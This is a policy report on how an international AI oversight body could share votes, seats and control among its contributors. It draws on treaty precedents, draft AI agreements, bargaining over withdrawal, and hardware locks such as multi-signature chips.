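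The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and probably the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan would not be a founder, to make it more likely that China would join later. The United States would receive 52% of the equity and the other founders 15% between them. Countries that obeyed the project's limits on AI training would share 10%, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages, though only countries could vote.

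The proposal ties votes to equity, but it does not base the American share on the value of what the United States would supply. Forethought chose a majority share because it thought Washington would accept nothing less, and the founders would then invest in proportion to their equity. How much equity a contribution buys is also negotiable. Forethought suggests that Taiwan might get equity at a reduced rate in return for providing chip factories.

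A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, including the choice of developer, the values built into the AI, its deployment and changes to the treaty, would need two-thirds of the votes. The proposal's main text also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree, but the draft treaty omits this condition.

The omission could let the United States take major decisions alone. Before any of the 23% is sold, members and other countries would hold only 77% of the equity, and the United States' 52% is 67.5% of that. If unsold equity does not count in the total, the United States would begin with more than the two-thirds of votes needed for major decisions. The same would be true if companies bought all of the 23%, because their shares carry no votes. The United States would fall below two-thirds once other countries had bought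 just over one percentage point of the equity. Under the main text, it would need the support of five of the other eight founders whatever happened to the equity. Forethought would also give founders kill switches for the data centres so that they could enforce the bargain through hardware.

As a reader who commented on the proposal objected, the United States could take most decisions against everyone else's wishes. The reader also said that the five English-speaking founders could take the rest, but this is incorrect because the 67% attributed to those five belongs to all nine founders. Together, the nine could carry every major decision without a vote from the rest of the world.

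Much of this design would not suit an oversight body. Investors in an AGI project would get a share of its profits, so they would have reason to contribute even without control. A testing body makes no profit, and a state that paid more than its neighbours might do so mainly for the votes. Investors in the same project also want the product to succeed, while a state that pays for tests may prefer weak ones if its own companies have to pass them. The separate list of major decisions would work well in an oversight body, and so would the rule that companies can contribute without voting. That rule would let the body take money from AI developers without giving them a vote on their own tests. EuroHPC similarly lets the chairs of its private members attend board meetings but not vote.

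### Whether the largest supplier can buy control

State A could control every ordinary decision by contributing $52 million a year, a small sum for a state whose AI companies earn billions. For the worked example, the table compares the members' power under the usual defences against such control, which are a 40% cap, with the excess shared equally as at Intelsat, and a double majority that also requires three of the four states to agree.

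| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50% of votes | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| More than 50%, with the cap | 50 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| More than 50%, and three states | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| At least 67% of votes | 50 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| At least 67%, with the cap | 50 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| At least 67%, and three states | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

At the lower quota, the cap stops A from deciding alone and lets the other three, now with 60 votes, act without it. At 67% the cap makes no difference, because the same coalitions win with or without it. A cap could also lead A to contribute only enough to reach 40%, since any more money would buy votes for others, or to pay a friendly state's contribution and gain a second vote. Intelsat's members had less room to limit their contributions this way, because their use of the satellites largely determined what they had to invest.

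The double majority prevents A from deciding alone at either quota, but A keeps a veto because B, C and D have only 48 votes. B would probably oppose the rule at the higher quota, where it would lose a third of its power to C and D, which contribute less. If only states count as members, the double majority is harder to get round than a cap, because A would have to persuade two governments instead of dividing up a payment.

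In oversight, a veto can be as valuable as control. If the body must vote before it suspends a dangerous model, A can protect its own developers by voting no. If models stay suspended until the body votes to release them, A can use its veto to hold back its rivals' products. The members could reduce both risks by barring a state from voting on models made by its own companies or their direct competitors, though in a small body this might leave too few votes to decide anything.

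Limiting weighted votes to decisions about the contributed resource addresses the source of the problem more directly. As at EuroHPC, B could have a large vote on upgrades to its cluster and D on new uses of its records, while the members set thresholds by another rule. ITER, an international project to develop fusion power, combines the two approaches. Forethought reports that the EU has about 45% of the votes and each other member about 10%, but that the budget, new members and changes to the agreement all require unanimity. If an AI body required unanimity for thresholds, every contributor would be protected, but the thresholds might never change.

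Members would still have to decide which questions concern only the resource, and could argue either way about a token limit like the one in AISI's cyberattack test. Intelsat left such disputes to the chair of its board, who ruled on whether a question was procedural or substantive. Two-thirds of the governors present and voting could overrule the chair, and for that purpose each had one vote, regardless of investment.

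## Reserved seats and classes of membership

Members of an oversight body can reserve seats for parties that meet a stated criterion, which avoids having to put a price on compute or evaluators. If a state that hosts a testing cluster meets the criterion, it gets the same vote as any other council member, whatever the cluster is worth. Members then argue over what the criterion measures and who applies it, rather than over prices. Parties that do not qualify may get a lesser class of membership that lets them attend or speak but not vote.

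### The council of the nuclear test-ban treaty

The closest precedent is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans all nuclear explosions. A worldwide network monitors for violations by recording vibrations in the ground, sea and air and sampling the air for radioactive material. The network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries when complete, according to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of CTBTO, the organisation that runs it. The host countries contribute in kind, as a state that hosted a testing cluster would.

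The *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1996) provides for an Executive Council of 51 states. Article II gives each of six regions a fixed number of seats. Each region must fill at least a third of its seats on the basis of states' "nuclear capabilities relevant to the Treaty" and any or all of three further criteria: the number of monitoring facilities a state hosts, its expertise in monitoring technology and its contribution to the budget. Each region decides which of the three matters most.

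One more seat in each region goes to the state that has waited longest to serve, and alphabetical order breaks ties. Regions fill their remaining seats by rotation or election. The table shows the result, with each third rounded up to a whole seat.

| Region | All seats | By capability and contribution (at least) | By longest wait | By rotation or election (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 10 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
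| Eastern Europe | 7 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Middle East and South Asia | 7 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| North America and Western Europe | 10 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| South-East Asia, the Pacific and the Far East | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 51 | 20 | 6 | 25 |

Hosting a station therefore gives a state a better chance of a seat but no right to one. The 89 hosts would compete for as few as 20 seats, and a region could put expertise or money ahead of hosting, or ignore hosting altogether. States on the Council serve for about two years and have one vote each. Most substantive decisions need two-thirds of all members, or 34 votes, so 18 members can block one. The 20 states chosen for capability and contribution could block a decision if they all voted together, but no region could do so alone.

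Under the treaty text published by the CTBTO, the Council would act on requests for on-site inspections, supervise the staff and submit the draft budget. It would answer to a conference of all member states, which would elect it and could give it guidelines.

The Council has never sat because the treaty is not in force. The treaty takes effect only after all 44 states on a list have ratified it. *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* (Bjertén, 2025) reported 187 signatures and 178 ratifications. According to a statement published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, ratifications from nine listed states are still missing, and one listed state has withdrawn its ratification. Each of these states can keep the Council from existing, which gives it far more power than a seat on the Council would.

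Meanwhile, a Preparatory Commission carries out the work. A plenary of all 187 signatories directs its policy, so a signatory with no stations has the same formal standing as one with several. States that have not signed may attend as observers.

The CTBTO had certified 293 stations by the end of 2025. Hosts have contributed for decades without a reserved seat, although some may have expected one eventually. Hosts also receive equipment and technical help, while all signatories can get the network's data whether or not they host a station. This suggests that an AI body could attract hosts without offering them seats, at least if hosting were a small burden. A seismic station is much less of a burden than a computing cluster that might attract spies or attack.

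### Helping the inspectors or having much to inspect

Two existing treaty bodies reserve seats on a different basis. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has a 35-member Board of Governors. Under the agency's Statute, the outgoing Board designates the ten member states most advanced in atomic technology, including the production of source materials such as uranium. If any of eight regions has no state among those ten, the Board adds that region's most advanced member state. In practice the Board designates 13 members, and a conference of all member states elects the other 22.

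The Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has 41 members. The Chemical Weapons Convention reserves 16 of these seats for the states with the most significant chemical industries in their regions, as measured by internationally published data. The reserved share ranges from one of five seats for Eastern Europe to five of ten for Western Europe and its partners. Regional groups choose which states fill the reserved seats and can consider other regional factors.

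The chemical weapons convention reserves seats for states with large chemical industries, which have many plants that inspectors may need to visit and without whose cooperation the convention could not work. The test-ban treaty's criteria of hosting monitoring stations, having monitoring expertise and contributing money favour states that help the inspectors, while its criterion of nuclear capability favours the states that most need watching. The IAEA's rule does some of both, since a state with advanced nuclear technology can supply experts but usually has more facilities to inspect.

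There is a good case for giving seats to the states with the most to inspect, because they bear most of the intrusion and may refuse to join a body in which states with nothing at stake can outvote them. But they also have the most to gain from weak inspections. Giving seats to states that help the body carries a different risk, that states will try to qualify by offering stations or staff it does not need. The test-ban treaty limits this risk by listing the stations itself, so a state cannot strengthen its claim to a seat by building more.

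In AI, very few states would qualify for reserved seats if the criterion were how much there is to inspect in each state. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects the governance of the most advanced AI to focus on five to ten of the world's largest companies. Reserving seats for their home states would mostly benefit the United States and China, which would probably control the body anyway. If the purpose is to give contributors a say, the seats have to be allocated according to what states contribute.

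The two criteria are also easy to confuse in AI, because a data centre can satisfy both. A neutral state might help the inspectors by running the body's tests on its cluster, while another state has data centres that train commercial models and are therefore something for the body to inspect. A rule that counted chips on a state's territory would treat the two states alike and probably give the seat to the second, which would have far more chips. The rule should count only computing capacity that the body uses.

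### Two vetoes in the superintelligence agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025, includes a full draft treaty that would ban the largest AI training runs and put most AI chips under monitoring. Article III sets up an Executive Council (initially the United States and China) and a Coalition Technical Body to coordinate the monitoring.

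The Council sets policy, adopts the budget, appoints the technical body's director-general and approves challenge inspections (inspections of suspected sites). It makes these decisions by consensus, and each member can veto any decision of the technical body. In an emergency, the director-general can immediately change some limits, including those on the size of training runs, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

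MIRI's researchers say they modelled the Council on the nuclear non-proliferation system's governing body, the IAEA's Board of Governors. The resemblance is slight, because most of the Board's 35 members are elected, whereas two named states would run the Council and either could block an inspection of itself.

The draft gives all other parties some part in the agreement, as the table shows.

| Matter | What a party outside the Council may do | Who decides |
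|---|---|---|
| Inspection of a suspected site | Request it, and approve the inspectors if its request succeeds | The Council, by consensus |
| Scope of the research ban | Send a representative to the division that defines it | The technical body, subject to any Council member's veto |
| Amendments | Recommend them through the director-general | The Council, by consensus |
| Council debates | Speak and see sensitive information, if invited | The Council |
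| Review of the agreement | Attend a conference every three years | No stated power to change the agreement |

The seat in the research division is the most valuable of these, because the division can make the strategic decision to redraw the line between permitted and prohibited research. Every party has a representative there by right. But the draft has no rule for how the representatives reach a decision, and either Washington or Beijing can overturn their decision with a veto.

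Invitations to Council debates are a form of decision-shaping. An invited party would probably hear about a proposal earlier than contributors to EU missions do. But the Council chooses whom to invite, and it could leave out a contributor that objected last time. NATO's partners at least keep their place in discussions for as long as they contribute.

Even if a third state lent inspectors, the most important posts would be reserved for the United States and China. Training runs above 10²² operations, a scale that 16 high-end chips could reach in about a week, would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The two countries would also interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Inspectors from other countries could join challenge inspections or help to monitor chips, but they could not stop a training run by refusing to approve it.

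States that host monitored chips would have to admit challenge inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. They would also have to switch off any chips whose activity the technical body could not verify. In return, they could keep using their chips for permitted work, which may be enough to make a state join but gives it no influence over the rules. Leaving would not help much either, since a departing state would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

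Contributors outside the Council would also have no financial argument for a vote, because only Council members pay for the regular budget. The EU's waiver of common costs has a similar effect, since it relieves contributors of a cost they could cite in asking for a vote.

### Joining the Council and leaving it

The draft has no criterion for a new Council seat. MIRI's researchers expect that states with significant power or "specific leverage over AI development" may join, and they leave the choice to negotiation. The Netherlands has an obvious case because its company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines used for the most advanced chips. Under the draft, any transfer of chip-making equipment between parties would need the Council's consensus. The Dutch government would have no vote, and would need American and Chinese permission for one of its country's most important exports.

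Taiwan has even more leverage but less chance of a seat. It makes most of the world's AI chips, but because its status is disputed, the researchers suggest that it declare itself bound by the agreement without becoming a party. It would take on the duties and open its factories to inspection, but would have no right to request an inspection elsewhere.

The existing members would have good reason to refuse both. A third member of this Council would get a veto over every inspection, budget and amendment, whereas a new member of a 51-seat council barely changes the others' power. The researchers argue that having few decision-makers makes the agreement more responsive. The Council could make a new seat easier to accept by leaving out the general veto. The Netherlands might, for example, have a full vote on transfers of chip-making equipment and a right to speak on everything else.

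Even with full membership, a newcomer would have fewer rights than the founders. The draft gives the United States and China by name, rather than Council members in general, the right to approve training runs and to receive all of the technical body's information unfiltered. The researchers' commentary mentions that other Council members might verify compliance in parallel, but giving them the same rights would require amending the draft.

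Removing a member would be harder still. Suppose the Netherlands joined in 2028 and a rival company began selling equally good machines in 2034. The Netherlands would lose its leverage but keep its veto. Article III has no rule for ending a seat. Changing the governance structure requires an amendment, which needs the Council's consensus, so the Dutch government could block it. A member that the others suspected of cheating could block its own removal in the same way. Even a member that had decided to leave would have to give a year's notice, and the article on withdrawal does not suspend its veto during that year.

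The test-ban treaty avoids most of this problem with two-year terms, because a region that has lost confidence in a state can choose another. It also takes away the vote of a state that owes two full years of contributions, unless the failure to pay is beyond the state's control. The treaty has no similar automatic rule for a host whose station stops working. An AI body should have one, since a cluster being offline for a year is at least as serious as unpaid contributions.

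A three-year term would fit the draft, which already provides for a review conference every three years. It is harder to decide what happens if the members cannot agree on renewal. An obsolete member can block its own removal if seats continue by default, whereas letting them lapse allows either superpower to expel a member for voting the wrong way. The members could avoid this choice by renewing a seat automatically whenever an independent certifier found that its holder still met the criterion. They would then need a criterion that someone outside the Council could check, and "leverage" cannot be checked that way.

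### Votes above a compute threshold

A compute threshold looks easier to check. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy group, proposed one around 2023 for an international forum on generative AI. SCSP's *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)* describes a body under the G20 that would write standards for national regulators to adopt. The body would not be a treaty organisation and could not bind its members.

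G20 members would belong from the start, along with any other state that was home to a generative AI company above the threshold. SCSP had the United Arab Emirates in mind. The companies would also be full voting members. States would together have twice as many votes as the companies, divided among the states according to how many qualifying companies each had, with at least one vote per state. Governments would pay most of the costs in line with their votes, whereas EuroHPC allocates some votes according to financial contributions.

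SCSP wanted governments to remain dominant over companies, but its formula counts each company twice, once for itself and once for its home state. Suppose ten companies have one vote each, so the states share 20 votes. If five states belong and the forum applies the minimum before scaling the votes up to 20, the result is as follows.

| State | Qualifying companies | State's votes | Votes with its companies | Share of all 30 votes |
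|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 10 | 16 | 53% |
| B | 3 | 5 | 8 | 27% |
| C | 1 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 9% |
| D | 0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 6% |
| E | 0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 6% |

Governments hold two-thirds of the votes, as SCSP intended. But if A's companies vote with their government, A has a majority of the whole forum. The companies could also vote together across borders. They have exactly a third of the votes, so they could block a decision if it needed more than two-thirds to pass, but SCSP does not set the share of votes needed to pass a decision.

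Contributors that are not home to a large company gain almost nothing from the formula. A state outside the G20 could host the forum's entire testing cluster or lend it evaluators and still not qualify, because the criterion depends on where a company has its headquarters. The hospital network might at best join the advisory committee that SCSP suggests for academics and civil society.

Somebody would also have to certify who was above the threshold, and SCSP does not say who would do this. It is also unclear what the certifier would measure, because SCSP refers in one place to a company above the threshold and in another to a model above it. A cloud provider may own a million chips and train nothing, while a developer may train an enormous model on rented chips. Whether the threshold counted owned chips or training computation would decide which of them got a vote.

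Companies hold most of the evidence, and their home governments would gain votes from a generous count. If one of A's six companies split into two, both above the threshold, the combined share of A and its companies would rise from 53% to 57% without any new chips. The certifier would therefore need to treat companies under common ownership as one. It would also need records it could check. The registers in MIRI's draft would help, since governments would have to list the location and serial numbers of chips in large clusters and update the list every 90 days.

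The threshold would also need regular revision, because training computation grows quickly. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much as GPT-2, its predecessor by two generations. A fixed threshold would soon admit dozens of ordinary companies, so members would have to raise it, knowing which of them each increase would exclude. SCSP does not explain whether members excluded because their training computation had not grown would lose their votes.

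A better approach may be for an AI body to certify a contributed cluster before its host qualifies for a seat, as the CTBTO does with its stations. A station counts as operational only after it has met published technical specifications, and the organisation reviews its status again after a major change in equipment. Testing whether a cluster works is also much easier than finding out how much computation a secretive company has used.

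### Associates, observers and the companies under test

*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) proposed three classes of membership before the network first met. Core members would be countries with an established AI safety institute or equivalent body. They would vote, lead working groups and have access to all shared resources. Associate members, whose government work on AI safety was at an early stage, would join working groups and observe decisions but not vote. Observers could include other countries, international organisations, universities and companies, which would contribute to particular projects.

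The main criterion here is the ability to help with testing, so a state with good evaluators would do better than under FAIRR. The hospital network could be an observer, but it would have no vote, even on tests built from its own records. Even a core seat would not guarantee much influence over the tests. Most or all of the international network's ten members might qualify for one, including Canada and Kenya, which ran no models in the joint exercises.

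Adan and colleagues also suggest a small secretariat in which the countries with the most developed institutes, probably Britain and the United States, would have permanent places. One to three other core members would rotate through the remaining places. Because the secretariat would organise meetings and pass on information, a permanent place in it could give a country more influence than a vote, especially in a network that rarely votes.

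A country's class would depend on whether existing members are willing to work with it, as well as on its capability. The researchers discuss making China an associate because members might be reluctant to work closely with it, although several Chinese institutions do work similar to that of the institutes elsewhere. Another option is to admit individual Chinese researchers or laboratories as observers. This flexibility makes it possible to include a rival at all, but it also means that a contributor can meet the stated criterion and still not get the seat if the core members dislike its government.

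Companies are the hardest case, because the body would be testing their products. SCSP would give them votes on the grounds that the private sector drives generative AI. Adan and colleagues would make them observers at most, invite them only where their expertise was needed and exclude them from discussions of the network's priorities. The companies might also have to keep the voluntary safety commitments they made at the White House and at a summit in Seoul.

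A working group might have to decide, for example, whether to test a model with its safety filters on or off. The developer knows best how the filters work and how easily users can get round them, but it also has an interest in testing with the filters on, because the model will look safer. The group needs the developer's evidence, which it could request in writing and publish except for anything secret. It does not need the developer's vote, so it could make its decision after the company had left the room.

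Treaty bodies give states seats even though states, like companies, have a conflict of interest when the body tests their national champions. A sovereign state can refuse to join, so the others have to offer it something in return for its consent, but a government can compel a company on its territory to accept tests without offering it a vote. This argument for denying companies a vote is weaker for a voluntary network that depends on them for access to their models. Such a network could threaten to remove a company's observer status for breaking its commitments, but the company could then cut off access to its model.

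FAIRR's standards would take effect only if national regulators adopted them, so company votes there would do less harm than on a body that could block a model. EuroHPC's practice of limiting votes to the contributed machine would also suit a company that lent spare chips for testing other firms' models. The company could vote on maintenance at that cluster but not on which models to test or what counts as a failure.

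## Conditions on use, withdrawal and technical locks

A contributor without a seat or vote still controls its own input, at least until it hands that input over. It can limit how others use the input, threaten to withdraw it, or supply it through hardware that will not run without the contributor's consent.

### Limits on troops, tests and records

Germany attached strict caveats to the use of its troops in Afghanistan. From 2005 its parliament's mandates kept them mainly in Kabul and the north, and let them help elsewhere only for a limited time and purpose. In early 2008 the United States asked Germany to send combat troops to the south, where the fighting was heaviest, and Germany refused. Germany's contingent was one of NATO's largest, but commanders had to plan the southern campaign without most of it, and more of the fighting fell to countries such as Canada.

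Germany had a vote in NATO, but a partner without one could have set the same limit on its own troops. The limit determined what German soldiers did and reduced what NATO could attempt in the south. It did not give Germany control of the strategy there, which other countries carried out with their own troops.

A hospital network could license its records to an AI oversight body for named tests in much the same way. If the licence covered tests of whether models recommend safe drug doses, the body would have to ask again before testing whether models can identify patients from anonymous records, and the network could refuse or insist on changes. The network would have no say over what the body did with a model that failed.

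A government that lends evaluators could reserve the right to publish any result its staff produce, perhaps after 60 days and without details that would help an attacker. The controlling states could still ignore a bad result, but they would have to do so publicly. They might respond by giving those evaluators less sensitive work, so it would help for the licence or secondment agreement to list the tests the government's staff will run.

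Evaluators can also see whether the body is keeping to the terms, because they are present while it works. The hospital probably can't check this once the body has a copy of its records.

### When a threat to leave works

If the controlling parties reject a condition, the contributor can threaten to leave. The controlling parties will then compare what they would lose by accepting the condition with what they would lose if the contributor left. The second loss is *L* × *T* + *R*, where *L* is the loss for each month without the contributor's input, *T* is the number of months needed to replace it, and *R* is the one-off cost of the replacement.

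A contributor that leaves loses something, such as payments, access to results or the goodwill of powerful states. It gains from leaving only if doing so spares it a greater harm. Harm that would continue after it left does not count towards this, however serious.

Suppose a state hosts the body's only testing cluster, and the controlling states decide to test military models there. The host thinks this would make the site a target and estimates the harm at $70 million. Leaving would remove that danger and cost it only $40 million. If it left, the controlling states would lose $10 million a month for 18 months and spend $60 million on a new site, for a total of $240 million. Testing the military models elsewhere would cost them $100 million, so they should agree to do that instead.

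Another state lends a team of evaluators. Without the team, the controlling states would lose $4 million a month for six months and spend $6 million on recruitment, a total of $30 million. The table compares, in millions of dollars, two disputes with each contributor. All figures are invented.

| Dispute | Controlling states' loss if the contributor leaves | Their cost of giving way | Harm the contributor escapes by leaving | Its cost of leaving | Likely result |
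|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host objects to military models; no spare site | 240 | 100 | 70 | 40 | The states give way |
| Same dispute, with a spare site ready | 20 | 100 | 70 | 40 | The host leaves |
| Evaluators' government objects to a looser threshold | 30 | 20 | 5 | 15 | The states refuse, and the evaluators stay |
| Evaluators' government objects to a long ban on its staff's later employment | 30 | 8 | 20 | 15 | The states give way |

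The government's threat to leave over the threshold is not credible. Leaving would cost it $15 million and spare it only $5 million, the value it places on not being associated with the decision. It may believe that a looser threshold will do it $25 million of harm, but leaving would not prevent the rest of that harm, because dangerous models would reach its citizens whether or not its evaluators stayed. The controlling states can work this out and refuse its demand.

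Withdrawal therefore gives a contributor more leverage over the use of its own people, site or records than over strategic decisions that affect everyone. A government could still carry out a threat to withdraw that looked irrational, out of anger or to make its next threat more believable. Its voters might also force it to leave.

The controlling states rarely know the contributor's figures, so they have to estimate the chance that it will leave. In the first dispute, they should give way if they think the chance that the host will leave is above about 42% (100 ÷ 240). In the dispute over the threshold, the cutoff is about 67% (20 ÷ 30). A host that is hard to replace can therefore get its way even if its threat to leave is doubtful, but the evaluators' government has to be much more convincing.

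The threat to leave is hard to use twice, because controlling states that have given way once have a good reason to prepare a spare site. In the second row, where they have one, the host objects as strongly as before and would still leave. The states would let it go, because losing the host would cost them $20 million and giving way would cost them $100 million. A contributor that expects several disputes may do better to ask for a lasting right, such as a veto over new uses of its site, while it is still hard to replace.

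### Chips that need several signatures

A technical lock can make such a right harder to take away. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, called a guarantee processor. All data and instructions to and from the chip would pass through this processor, which could check them against a set of rules. It might, for example, halt a large training run unless the model had passed a safety test. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

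Whoever can change the rules has a lot of control. Petrie and colleagues say this could be anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, prefer a small set of "approvers", probably major states or blocs. Every approver would have to sign each change with its own cryptographic key. The manufacturer would build the matching public keys into the guarantee processor, so the chip could check the signatures itself.

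An operator who disliked a stricter rule might not install it. To prevent this, each version of the rules would expire after a set time, perhaps three months, and the chip would stop working until the operator installed a current version. If the approvers could not agree unanimously on a new version, a majority could extend the old one.

Requiring every approver's signature protects each of them against the others, but it also means the group can adopt a new restriction only if its most risk-tolerant member accepts it. Adding approvers makes it more likely that one of them will be risk-tolerant enough to refuse. Negotiations also take longer, which could be a serious problem if AI is developing quickly.

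The alternative is a *k*-of-*n* rule, under which a change needs *k* of the *n* votes. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) sets out the check in a few lines of code. The chip ignores signatures from unknown parties, counts each authorised party once, and accepts the update once it has found *k* valid signatures.

If a change needs *k* of *n* signatures, blocking it takes at least *n* − *k* + 1 refusals. With *b* refusals, *n* − *b* signatures remain, and the change fails when that number is less than *k*. Under a seven-of-ten rule, four refusals block a change because only six signatures remain, while three leave the seven needed to pass it.

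Aarne and Petrie write that a state needs "at least *n-k* votes" to block new rules alone, but the correct number is *n* − *k* + 1. Under the seven-of-ten rule, their formula gives three votes, but a state would need four. When every party must sign, *n* − *k* is zero, so their formula would let a state with no votes block a change, while the correct formula requires one vote. The error does not alter their argument, but a state that relied on the formula and negotiated for three votes out of ten would not have the veto it expected.

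They expect major states to insist on a veto. Without one, the other states could punish a major state, or make it share its technology, by agreeing on a rule that slows the type of chip or model it mainly uses. A *k*-of-*n* rule, which requires only *k* of the *n* states to agree, might still appeal to states that fear one of them will become dominant but do not know which.

### Who would hold a key

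Most contributors would not be approvers. Aarne and Petrie reserve that position for parties with a lot of bargaining power, and suggest that smaller states share one approver's position as a bloc. The bloc would need a voting rule. If nine small states required five votes to sign, any five of them could withhold the bloc's signature and so block a change worldwide. A state hosting a testing cluster would have to persuade four others to block a change. If the nine required unanimity instead, each would have a global veto, which the major states would be unlikely to accept.

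Giving a contributor a key that covers only some changes makes more sense than giving it a veto over every rule, because a full veto would make it a controlling party. Petrie and Aarne would allow different kinds of change to need different signatures, with a large majority for a change to the whole system and a smaller one for adjusting a setting within an agreed range. An oversight body could extend this idea by requiring the host's signature for any new type of work at its site, but not for a change of threshold.

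The settings need to be chosen carefully, because if a smaller majority could change a test's token limit, it could in effect reverse a strategic decision without the votes needed to change the threshold.

### A jointly verified data centre

Harack and colleagues describe a lock that applies to a whole data centre in a neutral country. The state under inspection and the state checking it would both inspect and monitor the site, and in normal operation nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed. Each might also reserve the right to wipe or destroy the computers' memory if it thought the site was under attack.

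The building could encrypt all its output with one key from each side, so that neither side could read the results alone. Neutral parties could also hold keys. A host with one of these keys could stop anyone from reading results produced in breach of its terms, but could not read them alone. This would give the host a more precise veto over use of the site than cutting the power.

Harack and colleagues add that rival states could gradually move some of their own computing capacity to neutral sites, in step with each other. Each state would then have a reason to stay in the agreement, because breaking it would risk losing those chips. But in the bargaining account above, the controlling states would also lose more if a host closed its site, so they would need to spread the chips over several countries before moving many of them.

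### Records that stay with the hospital

Once the hospital hands over a copy of its data, there is usually no technical obstacle to stop the recipient from sharing or misusing it. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023) call this the copy problem in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*. They suggest that groups of data holders keep their datasets and let AI developers use them only through a controlled interface. In return, a group could demand, for instance, that the developer share information about its models' safety and accidents.

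Under this arrangement, the hospital would approve each test, and the body would receive a score instead of the records. Some cryptographic methods can keep both the records and the model secret during a test, but they need much more computation or communication between the parties. Other techniques limit how much anyone can infer about a single patient from the published results. The hospital could also require a second approval from a group representing patients.

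This changes the hospital's bargaining position more than a better licence would. If the hospital left, the body could no longer repeat its earlier tests, so it could not compare new models with old ones.

In return, the controlling states take on the risk that a hospital could alter the records before a test without their noticing. It might do so to help a company it worked with or to hide its own mistakes. The hospital could reduce this risk by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the dataset at the start, which would reveal any later change without revealing the records. The fingerprint would not show that the original records were accurate.

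### What exists and what is only designed

Inspection is the most mature of these methods. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as deployable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The strictest level of AI auditing, which combines short-notice visits with hardware checks and continuous monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible.

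Some parts of the multi-signature chip also exist. Phones and computers already accept software updates only with the manufacturer's signature, and requiring several signatures would be a modest extension. Confidential computing is in commercial use, and NIST's draft report *Hardware-Enabled Security* (2026) covers its use in protecting cloud data. But neither technology was designed to withstand a state that owns the building where the chip is kept and has months to attack it.

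The complete device was still a proposal in 2025. Petrie and Aarne estimated that an outside research effort to build a working version would cost between $10 million and $100 million. They thought a basic enclosure that reveals tampering might be ready in one to three years, and that designing a trustworthy guarantee processor would take 10 to 40 person-years. If manufacturers built the device into new chips, those chips would displace older ones at the frontier of AI development about four to eight years after the work began. Adding it to existing chips would be faster, but the device would be easier to defeat.

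The jointly verified data centre is at a similar stage. Harack and colleagues think construction could start immediately, although the centre's security problems remain unsolved. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists small, jointly secured clusters among the things researchers still have to build. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a schematic design for a gateway that would record traffic between a data centre and the outside world for later checking.

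Controlled access to data is further along. In 2023 Bluemke and colleagues described a project in which Twitter, Microsoft and the governments of the United States, France and New Zealand planned to let outside researchers audit the companies' recommendation systems with existing open-source software. They said the field lacked the general-purpose software needed for widespread use. The planned audits concerned companies' algorithms, so they are only indirect evidence that a hospital could impose terms on governments.

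Even if a lock worked, governments would have to accept it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements through hardware, assesses only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems. Those problems may be harder to solve than the technical ones, because a state that installed chips with such locks would give foreign governments a say in what its own computers could do.

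### Deadlock

If approvers cannot agree on new rules and the old ones expire, every chip stops. Aarne and Petrie's main safeguard is to make extending the old rules easier than changing them. For example, if a change needed the signatures of all ten approvers and an extension needed only six, one refusal would block a change, but it would take five to block an extension.

The safeguard is weaker in a small group. With three approvers, any two can refuse an extension and make demands of the third. Letting one approver extend the rules alone would prevent this, but that approver could then agree to a stricter version in public and secretly keep the old one running in its own data centres. Chips could report which version they were using, although a state might claim to have lost some of them. Aarne and Petrie also suggest storing each approver's key in a device that would not sign two conflicting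 versions.

Chips could also fall back on a permanent set of basic rules after an expiry. These rules could allow small computations and everyday uses of AI while blocking frontier research, so a deadlock would be damaging but not catastrophic. But Petrie and Aarne see no way to fix a security flaw in permanent rules without the users' cooperation.

Deadlock can also come from an accident or an attack. Harack and colleagues point out that if a licence needs five keys kept in five places, destroying one key prevents all future licences. A four-of-five rule would survive the loss, but each remaining key holder would then have a veto until the body replaced the missing key.

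An oversight body that relies on people rather than locked chips can use a simpler default, which is to keep applying the existing threshold until its members agree on a new one. This favours whoever prefers the existing one, but testing continues while the members disagree.

### Hostage-taking over unrelated disputes

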